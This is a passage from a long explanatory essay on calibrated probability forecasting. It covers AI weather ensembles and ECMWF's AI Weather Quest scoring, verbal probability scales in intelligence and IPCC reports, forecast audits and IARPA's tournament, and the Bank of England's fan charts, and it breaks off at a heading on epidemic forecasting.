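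The developers calculated the CRPS separately for each place, so it could not detect whether the members made sense as maps. In the two-town example, an ensemble with rain in both towns in a quarter of its members and in neither town in another quarter would get the same score as one with a single storm in every member. FGN avoids most such unrealistic maps because each forecast step draws on only 32 random numbers, which affect the whole globe at once. The rain in one town therefore cannot vary independently of the rain in the next. Alet and colleagues checked this by scoring averages and maximums over larger areas, where FGN also beat GenCast. Some of its humidity maps still showed faint honeycomb patterns.

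DeepMind has since built a version for tropical cyclones, training it on records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on global weather. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model predicted track, strength and wind structure about a day further ahead than earlier models. The system produced 50 predictions at a time in the 2025 season and 1,000 in 2026. With 50 predictions, the smallest nonzero chance an ensemble can show is 2%, which is too coarse for someone deciding whether to prepare for a rare disaster, while 1,000 predictions lower that minimum to 0.1%.

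ECMWF introduced a second version of AIFS in May 2026. It changed the ensemble's training penalty again, this time to account for patterns of different sizes. Air rises and sinks more realistically in the upgraded single forecast, but Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that this did not directly improve its verification scores. They concluded that developers need to examine the physics separately.

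### The AI Weather Quest

Since August 2025, ECMWF has also run a public contest, the AI Weather Quest, for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. At that range, the starting conditions are of little use to forecasters, and even the best systems improve only slightly on the base rate.

Each week, teams submit probabilities for temperature, air pressure and rainfall on a global grid, in the format described in ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*. For each place and time of year, ECMWF divides the past 20 years of weather into five equally common ranges, called quintiles, and teams state the chance that the week's weather will fall into each. If 85 of 100 ensemble members land in the fourth quintile and 15 in the highest, the team submits 0, 0, 0, 0.85 and 0.15.

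The score is the ranked probability skill score, a close relative of the CRPS. At each quintile boundary it takes the squared difference between the forecast chance of being below that boundary and the outcome, and it adds these up. It then compares the total with that of the reference forecast, which is the base rate of 20% for every quintile. For the forecast above, the score depends on the outcome as follows:

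| Quintile observed | Team's penalty | Base rate's penalty | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Highest | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 1.02 | 0.40 | −1.56 |
| Lowest | 3.02 | 1.20 | −1.52 |

The last two rows show a problem with scoring each place separately. The forecast was much further off when the lowest quintile occurred, yet it gets a slightly better skill score because the base rate also scored badly. If ECMWF averaged such ratios, teams could gain by exaggerating the chance of the middle quintile, where errors lower the score most. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* describes a better method for the seasonal rankings, which adds up the penalties over all places and weeks before dividing.

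Teams cannot look up the answers because they must submit their forecasts before the weather occurs. For the round that began on Thursday, 12 November 2026, they could use data timestamped up to 00:00 UTC that day and had to submit by the end of Sunday. The first week they forecast began on 30 November, and ECMWF was to publish the scores on 18 December. To enter a seasonal ranking, a team must submit forecasts every week for 13 weeks with the same model, so it cannot skip the hard weeks. Luck can still affect the ranking, since a team may enter three models and ECMWF ranks it by its best.

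### Results to date

Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that five models beat the base rate at both ranges from September to November 2025, and seven did so from December to February. MicroDuet, from a team with members at Microsoft, MIT, Harvard and other institutions, came first in both seasons. It uses machine learning to correct errors in the forecasts of ECMWF's physics model, and it significantly outperformed that model on all three quantities. The best model that used no physics forecasts significantly outperformed ECMWF's model only on rainfall.

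The margins are small. A method from Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, which came second in the winter at three weeks and third at four, also corrects and blends ECMWF's physics forecasts. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) includes these skill scores for it:

| | Lu Peng's model, days 19–25 | Physics model, days 19–25 | Lu Peng's model, days 26–32 | Physics model, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
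| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Air pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

A score of 0.089 means the forecasts' penalty was about 9% lower than the base rate's. Simple corrections helped most with rainfall, where the physics model was barely better than the base rate three weeks ahead and slightly worse at four.

It is less clear that the contest has made individual teams better. Talib and colleagues took the rise from five models to seven, along with higher scores further down the rankings, as a sign that teams were improving their systems. But in August 2026 a member of the contest's advisory board asked how much of the progress came from newcomers. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) found that new models accounted for much of the growth, while the number of established models beating the base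 rate had stayed fairly stable. Some of the strongest weeks also came during recent heatwaves and the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event, when the weather may have been easier to predict.

### Why calibration was easy to reward

Weather centers had unusually good data for training and testing probabilistic forecasts. ECMWF trained its ensemble on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 maps at four a day, each with up to 542,080 grid points. Every forecast predicts a number that somebody will soon measure or estimate, so verifiers do not have to argue about what counts as a correct answer.

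The CRPS also works as a training penalty, because it changes gradually as the ensemble members' forecasts change. Developers could therefore build the reward for calibrated uncertainty into the model. Training also avoids the public complaints that human forecasters in 1972 had to weigh against their Brier scores, although a broadcaster can still exaggerate the probabilities afterwards.

Much of the institutional work was also done before the AI models arrived. ECMWF had decades of experience with ensembles, an established score and a strong physics-based system for the AI models to beat. ECMWF enters its own models in the Quest, and a member of the winning MicroDuet team sits on the advisory board, but outsiders can check the rankings because ECMWF publishes the forecasts and the scoring code.

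The Quest's scoring also lets teams admit ignorance without penalty. A team that knows nothing beyond the base rate can submit 20% for every quintile and score zero, whereas a team with misplaced confidence scores below zero. In the winter season, only seven of the 18 teams eligible for the main ranking finished above zero at three weeks. The other 11 would have done at least as well by submitting the base rate everywhere. Calibrating the probabilities was among the main difficulties participants reported to ECMWF.

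## Probability words at intelligence agencies and the UN climate panel

Teams in the AI Weather Quest have to submit numerical forecasts, which can be checked against the weather within weeks. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists more often use words such as "likely". Their institutions have put much effort into defining these words but have seldom counted how often the events described as "likely" happened.

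### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) recounts how, a few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the estimate at the CIA, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This surprised the official, who had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

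A misunderstanding of that size can make a forecast worse than useless. If an analyst correctly puts the chance at 80% and the reader takes it to be 20%, the reader's figure has an expected Brier score of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Ten years later, military planners thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success," which Kennedy took to mean the odds were favorable. General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said the planners had expected "a fair chance" to mean "not too good."

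Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They started with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five levels: almost certain (93%), probable (75%), chances about even (50%), probably not (30%) and almost certainly not (7%). Each had a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it.

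Some colleagues resisted because they thought the definitions gave language a false precision. Kent called them "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. He admitted that they had one telling argument, that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* gave both sides some support, because it found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. Kent gave up on printing the chart in every estimate, and the CIA concedes in a later introduction to his essay that these efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail." In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main report series, but US analysts still mostly use words.

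### The scales in force

The agencies returned to the problem after a worse failure. In October 2002 they issued a badly mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programs that gave levels of confidence without explaining them. According to the National Intelligence University, this estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress to require that intelligence reports be evaluated, including on how well they expressed uncertainty. The resulting rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, date from 2007. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies.

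Britain's Defence Intelligence developed its own scale in the early 2000s. The current form, the probability yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The UN climate panel, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assesses climate research for governments, and its authors use a scale from a guidance note by the IPCC (2010). Each scale has seven main terms:

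| US agencies | Range | British agencies | Range | Climate panel | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
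| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

None of these scales seems to have changed in 2025 or 2026. Technical amendments to the US directive dealt with training and with the official who handles analysts' complaints. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed no newer version in July 2026. The British government had not updated its page since March 2025. The IPCC agreed on the outlines of its seventh assessment in February 2025 but does not appear to have replaced the 2010 note.

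The same word covers different ranges on different scales, so an event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's. The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges and has no term for an even chance. The panel's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and a reader who sees only "likely" cannot rule out that the event is nearly certain.

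The British government says it uses words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Using words loses little accuracy if readers know the scale. Suppose a US analyst puts the chance of an event at 80% and writes "likely", and the reader takes the middle of the range, 67.5%. The expected Brier score rises by only 0.125², or about 0.016. But a reader who should act on any chance above 30% cannot tell whether to act on "unlikely", which covers 20% to 45%. When researchers rounded 764,448 numerical forecasts about world politics to coarser categories, the forecasts consistently lost information, so at least some of the original precision was informative.

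Analysts in both countries also rate their confidence separately from likelihood. Confidence concerns the evidence behind a judgment. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in an estimate that a secretive government has a 50% chance of testing a missile. US rules prohibit analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them.

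### How readers interpret the climate panel

In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked American volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and state the probability they thought the panel meant. The answers often differed from the official definitions, even when the volunteers could consult them. People generally gave figures closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they understood "very likely" as less likely, and "very unlikely" as more likely, than it was meant to be.

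In 2014 the researchers published a larger study, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, in which some readers saw the numerical range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their interpretations were closer to the panel's definitions and distinguished the terms more clearly. In American samples, interpretations also varied with people's politics and beliefs about climate change, but adding numbers helped whatever their views. Weather researchers also found that putting a number beside a verbal description helped.

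The pull toward 50% may partly reflect averaging. Someone interpreting "very likely" can guess far too low but at most a few points too high, so careless answers alone would lower the average. But carelessness would not explain why the numbers helped, and readers of the actual report can be careless too.

The panel has not made such numbers routine. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticizes one of the panel's summaries for policymakers, on the impacts of climate change, for giving no numbers with the terms. The panel also has a confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high", that reflects the evidence and how far experts agree. The scale has no numerical equivalents, so nobody can check whether "high confidence" findings prove right as often as they should. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three of the panel's special reports, found that the reports continued a trend toward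 greater use of these confidence terms.

### The Canadian audit

One intelligence unit did keep the numbers needed to check its forecasts. Analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat put probabilities on their forecasts in internal drafts, using a nine-value scale from 0/10 to 10/10, and removed them from the finished reports. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

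The average Brier score was 0.074. Murphy's decomposition gives

0.016 (calibration) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074.

This is a skill score of about 0.69 relative to the base rate, higher than the Weather Service's 0.47 for next-day rain in winter. The higher score doesn't show that the analysts were better forecasters, because the questions differed and the analysts had some choice over which forecasts to make. For example, one analyst gave a 90% chance that neither of two countries would start a war within six months, which may not have been a very hard forecast.

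The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Their probabilities were on average 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%. They were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those more important to policymakers, which suggests that they became more cautious when mistakes mattered more. But they gave few probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they were not simply avoiding commitment.

Mandel and Barnes tested a correction that moves each forecast *f* away from 50%:

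*f*ᵃ ÷ (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ).

With *a* = 2.2, the value that worked best, the correction changes 75% to 92%. When the researchers rounded the corrected forecasts to the unit's own scale, 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%, and the calibration term fell from 0.016 to about 0.002. They chose *a* using the same forecasts they then corrected, so new forecasts might improve less. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast raised from 90% to 100% would also receive an infinite penalty if the event didn't happen.

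A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them after translating their verbal probabilities into numbers. The scored forecasts were also well calibrated but underconfident. The reports' key judgments did as well as the rest, which is some evidence that the good results were not mainly due to easy topics.

Other audits have found overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes an analysis of 199 US judgments about nuclear proliferation that were very overconfident at first but improved over the years. Friedman's own study asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that various statements were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score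 was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Two minutes of reading about earlier groups' overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274, a useful gain but still worse than 0.25.

These officials answered quick surveys on their own, whereas managers and colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend a forecast to skeptical readers makes analysts more careful. If so, general warnings against overconfidence could do harm in a unit like the Canadian one. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes analysts' training for drawing attention to overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence. An agency needs to score its forecasts to know which of the two its analysts should be warned about.

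### IARPA's forecasting tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. It asked about 500 questions on world politics and economics, each with a defined event and a deadline. Five research teams recruited forecasters and submitted probabilities every day for the open questions. IARPA compared their accuracy with that of a simple average of a control group's forecasts.

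The tournament used Brier's original scale, from 0 (best) to 2, and averaged the score over the days that a question was open. Suppose a forecaster says 60% for 50 days and 90% for the next 50, and the event happens. The daily scores are 0.32 and 0.02, for an average of 0.17. Moving to 90% after only 20 days would have given 0.08. Forecasters therefore gained by recognizing good evidence early, but moving to 90% without such evidence would have made their expected score worse.

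The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead, recruited more than 2,000 people. It randomly assigned some of them to a short course in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams that shared information. Each year it put roughly the best 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into teams together. It combined forecasts by giving more weight to recent ones and to those from people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. If ten people say 70% for ten different reasons, the combined evidence may justify 90%.

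In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It beat competing university teams by 30% to 70%, and IARPA dropped those teams after two years. The training course improved accuracy by about 10%, and people in teams were 23% more accurate than those working alone. The estimates for training and teamwork are more convincing because people were randomly assigned to these conditions rather than choosing them.

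*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants over two years, found that individual accuracy was surprisingly consistent, so the volunteers' success was not just luck. Open-mindedness, cognitive ability, political knowledge, training and teamwork all predicted accuracy. The participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so a random sample of the public might not have done as well. They were also somewhat overconfident. Friedman notes that events they rated at 95% happened about 85% of the time. Overall, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 point.

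Tetlock and Gardner also say that the project outperformed professional analysts who had access to classified information. Comparing forecasting methods inside the agencies has proved harder. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared 99 forecasts from US intelligence reports with those of the agencies' own prediction market, where participants bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. The market was more accurate. But the reports seldom gave numbers, so other analysts had to estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions. The readers' personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. Stastny and Lehner may therefore have measured how well people could infer probabilities from prose rather than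 how much the reports' writers knew.

### Why routine scoring did not follow

US agencies evaluate reports mainly on how analysts reached and expressed their judgments. Directive 203 has an accuracy standard, and ODNI notes that clear wording makes it possible to assess accuracy later, but the directive prescribes neither a scoring rule nor a record of outcomes. An analyst can meet the standard for expressing uncertainty by using "very likely" correctly and explaining the evidence, even if most of the "very likely" events never happen. *The ODNI Rating Scale* (2019) questions whether the method for grading reports is reliable or valid even for assessing how analysts reached and expressed their judgments.

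Vague judgments are one obstacle to scoring outcomes. The Canadian reports in the 2014 audit contained 3,881 judgments. A quarter explained past or current events, and 15% were conditional, such as "if X happens, then Y is likely". Others had no number or an unclear outcome. The auditors could cleanly score the remaining 1,562, or 40%. Supporters of scoring can answer that this was still ample data, and that IARPA avoided the problem by defining each event in advance. Skeptics can reply that the easiest questions to define may not be the most important. A policymaker may care more about whether an alliance is weakening than about whether a particular minister resigns by June.

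Long time horizons cause a similar problem. The Canadian forecasts mostly covered a year or less, but the climate panel makes projections for 2100, which its authors will not live to check. Scoring the panel's shorter-term projections would help, though good forecasts for 2035 would not guarantee good ones for the end of the century.

Intelligence forecasts can also change what they predict. If analysts warn of an 80% chance of attack and the government deters it by sending troops, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 even though it was useful. Nobody invaded Yugoslavia in 1951, so Kent's 65% would score 0.42, but that does not show whether the figure was too high. Analysts can forecast what will happen if their government does nothing, but a verifier can score that only when the government does nothing. This objection to scoring forecasts is strongest for warnings to powerful governments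 and weaker for the many Canadian forecasts about events that Ottawa was unlikely to influence.

Agencies also fear how others would use the scores. Even a calibrated analyst's 90% forecasts sometimes fail, and a hostile politician can quote the failures. According to Friedman, US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on accuracy because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. That fear has probably grown. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that US intelligence officers are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. Mandel and Barnes think a scorecard could instead protect analysts from pressure to warn more after a missed attack and less after a false alarm. It would do so only if critics judged analysts by their whole record, which an agency cannot guarantee.

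Policymakers have rarely asked for calibrated forecasts. Kent complained that analysts could not even abstain, because if they said something was impossible to estimate, an official would ask, "what are you paid for, anyway?" In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst writes that of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited, only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework. The analyst says the best work was often a quick email or phone call, and that a customer who heard "likely" usually didn't need to know whether it was "very likely". The analyst would replace the seven categories with four, which might make the scale easier to use but would make it harder for a reader with a particular threshold to decide whether to act.

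Some of this indifference may come from not knowing that scoring is possible. When Friedman gave officials individual feedback on their calibration, people in every group said they had never received anything like it or known that anyone could collect such data.

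## The Bank of England's fan charts

Since 1996 the Bank of England has published numerical probabilities for future inflation in graphs called fan charts, whereas intelligence agencies and the UN climate panel have mostly expressed uncertainty in words. The numbers allowed outside economists to check the Bank's calibration. A 2024 review for the Bank advised it to drop the charts, but it was still publishing them in late 2026.

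### Why the Bank adopted them

Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992. Interest rates take time to affect prices, so the Bank has to set them using a forecast. From February 1993 it published its forecast as a line covering the next two years, with a shaded area around it. The area extended above and below the line by the average size of the Bank's errors over the previous ten years, so inflation should have landed inside it just over half the time.

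*The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998) explains why the Bank's earlier chart, which showed its inflation forecast as a line within a shaded area, was unsatisfactory. Readers often mistook the edges of the area for limits, and they paid too much attention to small changes in the line. The area was also symmetrical, even when the Bank thought inflation was more likely to exceed the forecast than to fall below it. Staff spent at least as much time discussing how the forecast could be wrong as refining it, but the chart reflected none of those discussions. The fan chart replaced it in February 1996.

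### How to read the bands

A fan chart shows time on the horizontal axis and inflation on the vertical axis. In the original version, the darkest red band at each date had a 10% chance of containing inflation. The next shade, on both sides of it, brought the total to 20%, and so on up to 90%. The remaining 10% lay in the white space outside the fan. The bands widen as the forecast extends into the future, which gives the chart its fan shape.

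Behind each date is a distribution called a two-piece normal, made of halves of two bell curves with different widths, joined at the peak. If the peak is at *m*, the relative likelihood of inflation being *x* is proportional to

exp(−(*x* − *m*)² ÷ 2*s*²),

where *s* takes one value, *s*₁, below the peak and another, *s*₂, above it. The chance of inflation above the peak is *s*₂ ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂). The average of the distribution exceeds the peak by about 0.8 × (*s*₂ − *s*₁).

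Suppose that for some date the peak is 2.5%, which was the inflation target in the late 1990s, and that *s*₁ is 0.8 and *s*₂ is 1.2. The chart would then show these bands:

| Chance that inflation falls inside | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.40% | 2.65% |
| 50% | 1.96% | 3.31% |
| 90% | 1.18% | 4.47% |

Inflation has a 6% chance of landing above the fan and a 4% chance of landing below it. The most likely value is exactly on target, but inflation has a 60% chance of exceeding the target, and the average of the distribution is 2.82%.

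Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to building the chart around the most likely value because it can understate average inflation over several years, which policy is supposed to control. Wallis proposed bands with equal chances of inflation falling above or below them. In the example, the 50% band would run from 2.11% to 3.47%, which makes the risk of overshooting easier to see.

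### Choosing the center, width and skew

Since 1997 the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, has been responsible for the forecast. Britton and colleagues describe how it chose the shape of the fan in a series of meetings with staff. The committee set the center by agreeing on the most likely assumptions about the economy, which staff then ran through a model. It set the width by starting from the forecast errors of the past ten years and deciding whether the future looked more or less uncertain than usual.

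The skew came from particular risks. In 1997 several building societies, which are lenders owned by their customers, became banks and paid those customers windfalls. The Bank thought people would probably spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but that spending was much more likely to be above this amount than below it. In such cases staff reran the model with a different assumption, and the committee gave the result a probability weight. If higher spending would add 0.8 percentage points to inflation and the committee gave it a weight of 25%, the average forecast would be 0.2 points above the most likely one. The committee could ask for changes if the finished fan did not match its views, so the bands expressed its judgment rather than a purely statistical estimate.

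### How often outcomes fell in the bands

The forecasts assumed that interest rates would not change. If a chart showed inflation above target in two years, the committee could raise rates and prevent it, much as a government can prevent an attack that its analysts predict. *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (Wallis, 2004) therefore concentrated on forecasts for one year ahead, when a change in rates has had little time to take effect.

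Wallis calculated where each outcome fell in the distribution the Bank had forecast. If the forecasts were calibrated, about a quarter of outcomes should fall in each quarter of the distribution.

| Part of the forecast distribution | One year ahead | Current quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 4 | 5 |
| Second quarter | 6 | 9 |
| Third quarter | 9 | 7 |
| Highest quarter | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 26 |

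At one year ahead, 15 of the 22 outcomes (68%) fell in the middle half of the distribution, where only 11 should have. If the errors followed a bell curve, this suggests the fans were about one and a half times as wide as they should have been. The central forecasts had an average error close to zero. Wallis found that the National Institute of Economic and Social Research also overstated the uncertainty in its forecasts, and thought both institutions were basing their estimates of uncertainty on errors from a period when inflation had been less stable.

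With only 22 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would get 15 or more in the middle half about 7% of the time, even if the forecasts were independent. These were not, because one unexpected event can affect several overlapping forecasts. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) also warned that so few charts made it difficult to tell forecasting ability from luck.

Users may care more about one probability than about the whole distribution, so *Evaluating the Bank of England Density Forecasts of Inflation* (Clements, 2004) also examined the Bank's probabilities that inflation would fall in ranges relevant to the committee's remit.

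The surge in inflation after the pandemic tested the fans in the opposite direction. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the forecasts of mid-2021. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the typical error in its one-year inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. A symmetrical 90% band would have included an 8-point miss only if the fan's standard deviation had been almost 5 points, eight times the typical error before the pandemic.

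The Bank attributes about half of the peak error to energy prices, which rose further after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most of the rest to other global factors. Outside forecasters did no better over the decade. But a probability forecaster only has to allow enough room for surprises as large as a war, not predict the war itself. Basing the fans' widths on past errors worked badly in both periods, because past volatility was a poor guide to what came next.

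The charts did better in a comparison over a longer period. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the inflation fans "relatively well calibrated" and the economic growth fans less so. Quantile regression, which predicts chosen percentiles directly from economic data, did better than the fans in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. Fans that are too wide in calm years and too narrow in turbulent ones may look about right when researchers pool them, but that would not help someone using a single chart.

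### The Bernanke review

In July 2023, after the surge in inflation, the Bank announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, would review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) drew on about 60 interviews with people inside and outside the Bank. Bernanke and his team found that other central banks' forecasts had worsened about as much as the Bank's. The most serious problems they identified were outdated software and poorly maintained models, not the fan charts.

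The review, which the Bank of England published in April 2024, nevertheless recommended eliminating the fan charts. It gave three reasons: the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", added little to what the Bank could say more directly, and received little public attention.

One weakness of the fan charts was that they combined a width based largely on past forecast errors with a skew based on the committee's opinions about current risks, and presented the result as a single probability distribution. In November 2022, Deputy Governor Ramsden described a "historically large skew" as the Bank's way of quantifying the risk of higher inflation, in remarks quoted in Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*. A large upward skew can make the most likely inflation rate look reassuring even though the average forecast is much higher.

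Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish its record of forecast errors, explain recent ones and describe the main risks in words. He also recommended publishing scenarios, which work out what would happen if, for example, energy prices rose or the economy did not respond as the Bank expected. Unlike a fan chart, which shows only how wrong a forecast might be, a scenario can show why it might be wrong and how interest rates might respond.

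The proposal to retire the charts was a key theme in the responses that Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarize in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*. Alan Taylor, a member of the rate-setting committee, gave one of the fullest defenses of the charts in *Central reservations* (2026). He accepts that the Bank mixed statistics with ad hoc judgments and sometimes got the center and skew wrong, but he blames how the Bank made the charts, not the idea behind them. He argues that uncertainty remains when the Bank stops drawing it, and that a forecast without a fan may look more precise than it is, so the Bank loses credibility when an ordinary error follows.

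Taylor also argues that scenarios cannot replace a probability distribution. Staff need a central forecast to build them from, and readers may wrongly assume that the middle of three scenarios is the most likely. He suggests giving the public some guidance on how likely the scenarios are.

Without that guidance, nobody can score scenarios for calibration. If inflation follows the worst of three published paths, the Bank can say it published that path, whether it had privately given it a 5% or a 40% chance. Scenarios are better for explaining a policy, but replacing fan charts with them would remove the part of the forecast that outsiders could check.

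### What the Bank has published since

The Bank said in April 2024 that it was committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. It has adopted scenarios but has only partly followed the advice on fan charts. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, announced that the charts would continue "for now", based only on past forecast errors. The committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the fan.

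In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast, which Reuters (2026) attributed to uncertainty over the Iran war. Taylor says the only other time in recent memory that the Bank left out the central forecast was May 2020, early in the pandemic, when it published a single "illustrative scenario" in place of both the forecast and the fan.

The central forecast was back by July. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has fan charts for inflation, economic growth and unemployment, alongside two scenarios. These are its inflation figures for the last quarter of each year:

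| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection | 3.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse inflation scenario | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Weaker demand scenario | 3.8% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The fans now have fewer bands, covering 30%, 60% and 90% of the distribution. Their width reflects forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic because it was exceptional. This may make the fan a better guide to ordinary years, but the outer bands and the white space beyond them are meant to account for exceptional events.

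Dropping the judgmental skew answers one of Bernanke's criticisms but strengthens another, since a fan based only on past errors adds little to a table of those errors. It also separates the probabilities from the committee's view of current risks. For late 2027, the adverse scenario is 1.5 points above the central projection and the weaker demand scenario only 0.4 points below it. The scenarios have no probabilities, so these gaps do not prove that the risks are lopsided, and the fan is not designed to show whether they are.

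### Who had a stake in calibration

Wallis notes that the Bank published an analysis of its forecasting record every August from 1999. In August 2000 it acknowledged that its recent errors appeared smaller than in the past, since outcomes had been close to the center of the fans, but it did not reduce its measure of uncertainty.

The Bank had little reason to hurry to narrow its fans. Britton and colleagues had observed that forecasters are always tempted to think the present is unusually uncertain, and a wide fan makes it less likely that inflation will land outside it and embarrass the committee. Even a proper scoring rule would have penalized excess width only mildly. With errors of the size Wallis measured, a fan one and a half times as wide as it should have been would have had an expected continuous ranked probability score, the measure weather centers use for ensembles, only about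 5% worse than that of a calibrated fan.

The committee's reputation depends on controlling inflation. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, writes in the foreword to the 2026 evaluation that the committee's job is to meet the inflation target, "and that is how it should be judged." This is reasonable, because a well-calibrated committee that set interest rates badly would still be doing its job poorly. But it means that nobody's reputation depends on the calibration of the bands. The evaluation tests the most likely forecasts for accuracy, bias and efficient use of information, and its three criteria do not include the calibration of the fans.

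There is less evidence about whether people used the charts. A company agreeing to a two-year wage deal could use the chance that inflation will exceed 4%, but it had to work that out from the chart's shades of red. Bernanke's finding that the public paid little attention suggests that few people did so, although financial firms with their own analysts may have.

Users also had little chance to learn how far to trust the bands. People can check a rain forecast the next day, but one-year inflation forecasts overlap so much that they provide only about one independent test a year. At that rate, inflation should fall outside a calibrated 90% band about once a decade.

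## Epidemic forecasting contests at the US disease control agency

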